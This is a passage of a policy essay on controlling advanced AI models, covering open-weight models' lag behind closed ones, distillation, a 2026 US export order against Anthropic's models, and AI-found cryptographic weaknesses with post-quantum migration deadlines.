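A closed model can in effect become open if someone steals its weights, leaving the developer with no more control than Zimmermann had over PGP. American rules have also treated open and closed models differently. The Biden administration's "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

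The US government could instead ban American companies from publishing weights. Bernstein's case suggests that such a ban might be hard to defend in court. However, the judges valued source code partly because programmers read it to exchange ideas, and people can't read a model's trillion weights that way. The ban would also not cover the best downloadable model, which is Chinese.

### How far behind the downloadable models are

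*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight and closed models on a general index of AI performance. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high to when the open model's weights came out. The leading open-weight model in the comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 4 November 2026 and matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind at release. Several leading open-weight models since 2024 have started out roughly two to six months behind.

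Kimi's lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model. A lag measured this way grows by one day every day until somebody releases a stronger one, and then it drops.

Other researchers have found longer lags, especially for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

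| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, on the day of release | About 2 to 6 months |
| Raschka | General index, best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Its own general index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Its own cyber tests, 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 |

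The estimates differ partly because they test different skills. Epoch AI finds a longer lag for hacking than for general ability, so a government worried about cyberattacks may have somewhat more time than the general indexes suggest. It may have less time for some other skill that nobody has measured separately.

The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, which compares results on 17 tests, puts the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, or on similar ones, which raises its score more than its ability. If makers of open-weight models do this more than their closed rivals, the shorter figures in the table understate the lag.

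All these figures compare open-weight models with closed models that the public can use. Laboratories usually have stronger unreleased models, and Raschka notes that they may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The time between a laboratory first seeing an ability and everyone having it is therefore longer than the table shows. This gives defenders more of what Toner calls the adaptation buffer, if someone tells them about the ability. But Moonshot and other Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, and a foreign government with access to those could be much closer behind than the published lag suggests.

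A lag does not measure what attackers can already do without the best model in the world. Epoch AI also reported in October that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The programmers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them.

### Does distillation explain the narrow gap?

A developer can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, often with the reasoning that led to them, and trains its own model to produce similar text. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that it had trained several small models this way on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its large R1 model. One of the small models reasoned better than a model of the same size that had instead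 been trained by trial and error on problems.

Distillation is common and lawful in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of doing so on an "industrial scale". Reuters reported in November that, according to an American official, Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

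How much an American rule could achieve depends on who is right. If the official is right, a rule could be effective because the stronger models run on computers that American companies control. Stricter checks on customers would make it harder to collect millions of answers, and rivals cannot train on answers from a model that nobody outside the company can use. If the other two are right, Chinese developers would keep most of their speed.

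There is a little evidence in Raschka's dates. Moonshot matched Fable 5.1 within 64 days of its release, which left little time to collect answers, train a model on them and test it. Distillation from earlier models could still have helped a lot. Amazon, which has a strong commercial reason to respect other American companies' terms, is about three months behind Moonshot. That fits the official's account, but Amazon may simply have built a weaker model.

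### Three weeks in June

The order of 12 June 2026 that cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the clearest recent example of a government using its power over a closed model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a licence for something the general rules allow. The order covered even the foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff, because American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country.

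The department often sends such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), an order covering every foreigner in the world had no precedent. The department had advised for years that renting out computing power was not an export, yet the order controlled the use of a program that stayed on American computers.

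The US government's broader worry was that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere might misuse such models (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Anthropic replied that these weaknesses in its safeguards were minor and that other companies' models had them too. If so, a spy could have used another company's model, and the order achieved very little. The government did not publish the letter, so outsiders could not judge.

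In late June the department let Anthropic give selected partners access again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 was back worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, later told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

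One letter to one company shut off two of the world's most capable models everywhere within a day, something the State Department never came close to doing with PGP. But it worked only because Anthropic had kept the weights to itself. A similar letter to Z.ai, which released GLM-5.2 the following day, would not have had the same effect. The US government could have tried to stop American cloud companies from hosting that model, but anyone who had already downloaded it would still have had a copy.

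Other models also soon matched the ability that Washington was holding back. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, less than five months after the order, scored higher than Fable 5 on the index that Raschka uses. For hacking, the department's particular concern, Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months would mean that other models caught up at about the turn of the year. If the order had stayed in force, it would have delayed wider access to these abilities by some months, but it would also have deprived every lawful user of the models. The delay would have been useful if hospitals and power companies had spent it repairing their software.

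### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic published a joint statement with OpenAI about discoveries that a government might well want to contain (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies, working separately, had used unreleased models to find mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, have restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods or saying exactly when they made the discoveries.

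On the web, public-key cryptography, the kind most in doubt, lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key and lets a website prove its identity with a certificate. The older systems depend on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve, if anyone built one. The US standards agency, NIST, therefore issued "post-quantum" standards in 2024 that depend on different mathematics. The two companies say that the new findings do not affect those standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. The NSA and two other government offices had said on 2 December that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

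Some of the early alarm came from confusion with another discovery. On 30 November Anthropic had published research on lattices, the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin explains in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) that using that result would take a quantum computer larger than the universe. NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards.

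Anthropic has published some such findings. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which it released in July 2026, describes an attack on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. The December findings affect systems in use and those two attacks did not, which is a sensible reason to treat them differently.

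The secret has been hard to keep. Nobody in authority has named the weak algorithms, but the NSA had to tell people what to use instead, and readers compared its list with the older advice. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from this that there was an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that would not need a quantum computer. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source that P-256, one of these curves, was "broken", though cryptographers use that word even for attacks that are far from practical. Google then announced that Chrome would stop trusting certain P-256 keys. A rival laboratory now has a good idea of where to look, much as an attacker can learn about a flaw in Firefox by reading the fix.

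Soghoian objects to the secrecy because it leaves people guessing about what to replace. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, advised assuming that RSA, the other main system, was affected too, while Bellovin concluded from the NSA's advice that RSA was still acceptable. Replacing systems in a panic is more expensive than following a plan, and a botched change can take down important services. These are real drawbacks of secrecy, but publishing the method would have given it to attackers before anyone had switched systems.

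This was also not strictly a national control, because the two companies chose to withhold their methods, in consultation with the government, and no law has stopped anybody in China from making the same discovery. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that some people argued for restricting cryptographic research at American AI companies. The companies, which have an interest in avoiding such restrictions, replied that "American labs are not the only research labs", and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. This is the futility argument again, but it is more convincing here than it was for centrifuges, because a restriction would also have kept defenders from learning that they had a problem.

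### Is a lag of months enough?

The findings give a rare chance to compare a lag with the time a particular defence needs. The post-quantum standards for this defence already exist, and several organisations have published dates for adopting them or for removing the most doubtful keys.

| Who | What they plan to finish | Deadline | Time from 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Chrome | Refusing certificates that depend on an authority's P-256 key | 15 March 2027 | About 3 months |
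| Anthropic and OpenAI | Moving their own systems | First half of 2027 | Up to 7 months |
| Cloudflare | Moving its whole network | End of 2027 | About 13 months |
| US federal agencies | Completing the move | 2030 | About 3 to 4 years |

Nobody knows when the lag will start. Suppose a company releases a model in March 2027 that can find these weaknesses, and open-weight models take two to seven months to match it. Anyone could then gain the ability between May and October. Chrome's change would be in force and the two laboratories would probably have finished, but Cloudflare might not have, and the federal government would be years away from finishing.

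That date may be too early. A model that matches another's average score might not match its best mathematical work, and turning a weakness in the mathematics into a usable attack can take much more work. The date could also come sooner if a foreign laboratory with a good unreleased model follows the hints.

Chrome's deadline shows how fast a change can happen when one company can force it. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) sets a rule for websites in every country, which no government has the jurisdiction to do. Visitors to a site that ignores the rule will see a full-page warning. According to Hurst's *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (2026), about one in four current web certificates depend on a P-256 key belonging to the authority that issued them or to one above it, but nearly all of them will expire before March anyway. Most website owners will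 get a suitable replacement without noticing. The change is a stopgap, however, because the new certificates can use RSA or a larger elliptic curve, neither of which would withstand a quantum computer, and Chrome will not yet check the website's own key.

GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) reports that 73% of human connections to Cloudflare's network already use post-quantum key agreement to keep messages secret. Cloudflare (2026) has brought forward its 2029 deadline for the rest of the upgrade. American programmers can publish the necessary code for anyone in the world to use, which would have required a licence in 1995.

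A lag cannot protect messages that somebody has already recorded. The NSA warns, in a passage quoted by Schneier (2026) in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt it later. An embassy that encrypted its cables with a weak key in 2024 cannot protect them by changing the key in 2027. Bellovin points out that this matters a great deal to the NSA, which has secrets to keep for 75 years, but hardly at all for data such as an old shopping list.

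Users with old equipment and little money will be the slowest to move to quantum-resistant encryption. The NSA wants operators to identify devices that they cannot update, and a security company expects poorly funded infrastructure operators to find the move hardest (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Officials set their timetables assuming that such users had years to switch. NIST's plan, set out as recently as October in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), would allow the old algorithms until 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), but NIST is now preparing a faster schedule.

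Earlier changes of this kind give little reason to expect that everyone will keep to it. In 2005 the NSA urged its partners to switch from RSA to elliptic-curve cryptography. Ten years later some had still not switched, and the agency told them not to spend much on doing so because they would soon have to switch again.
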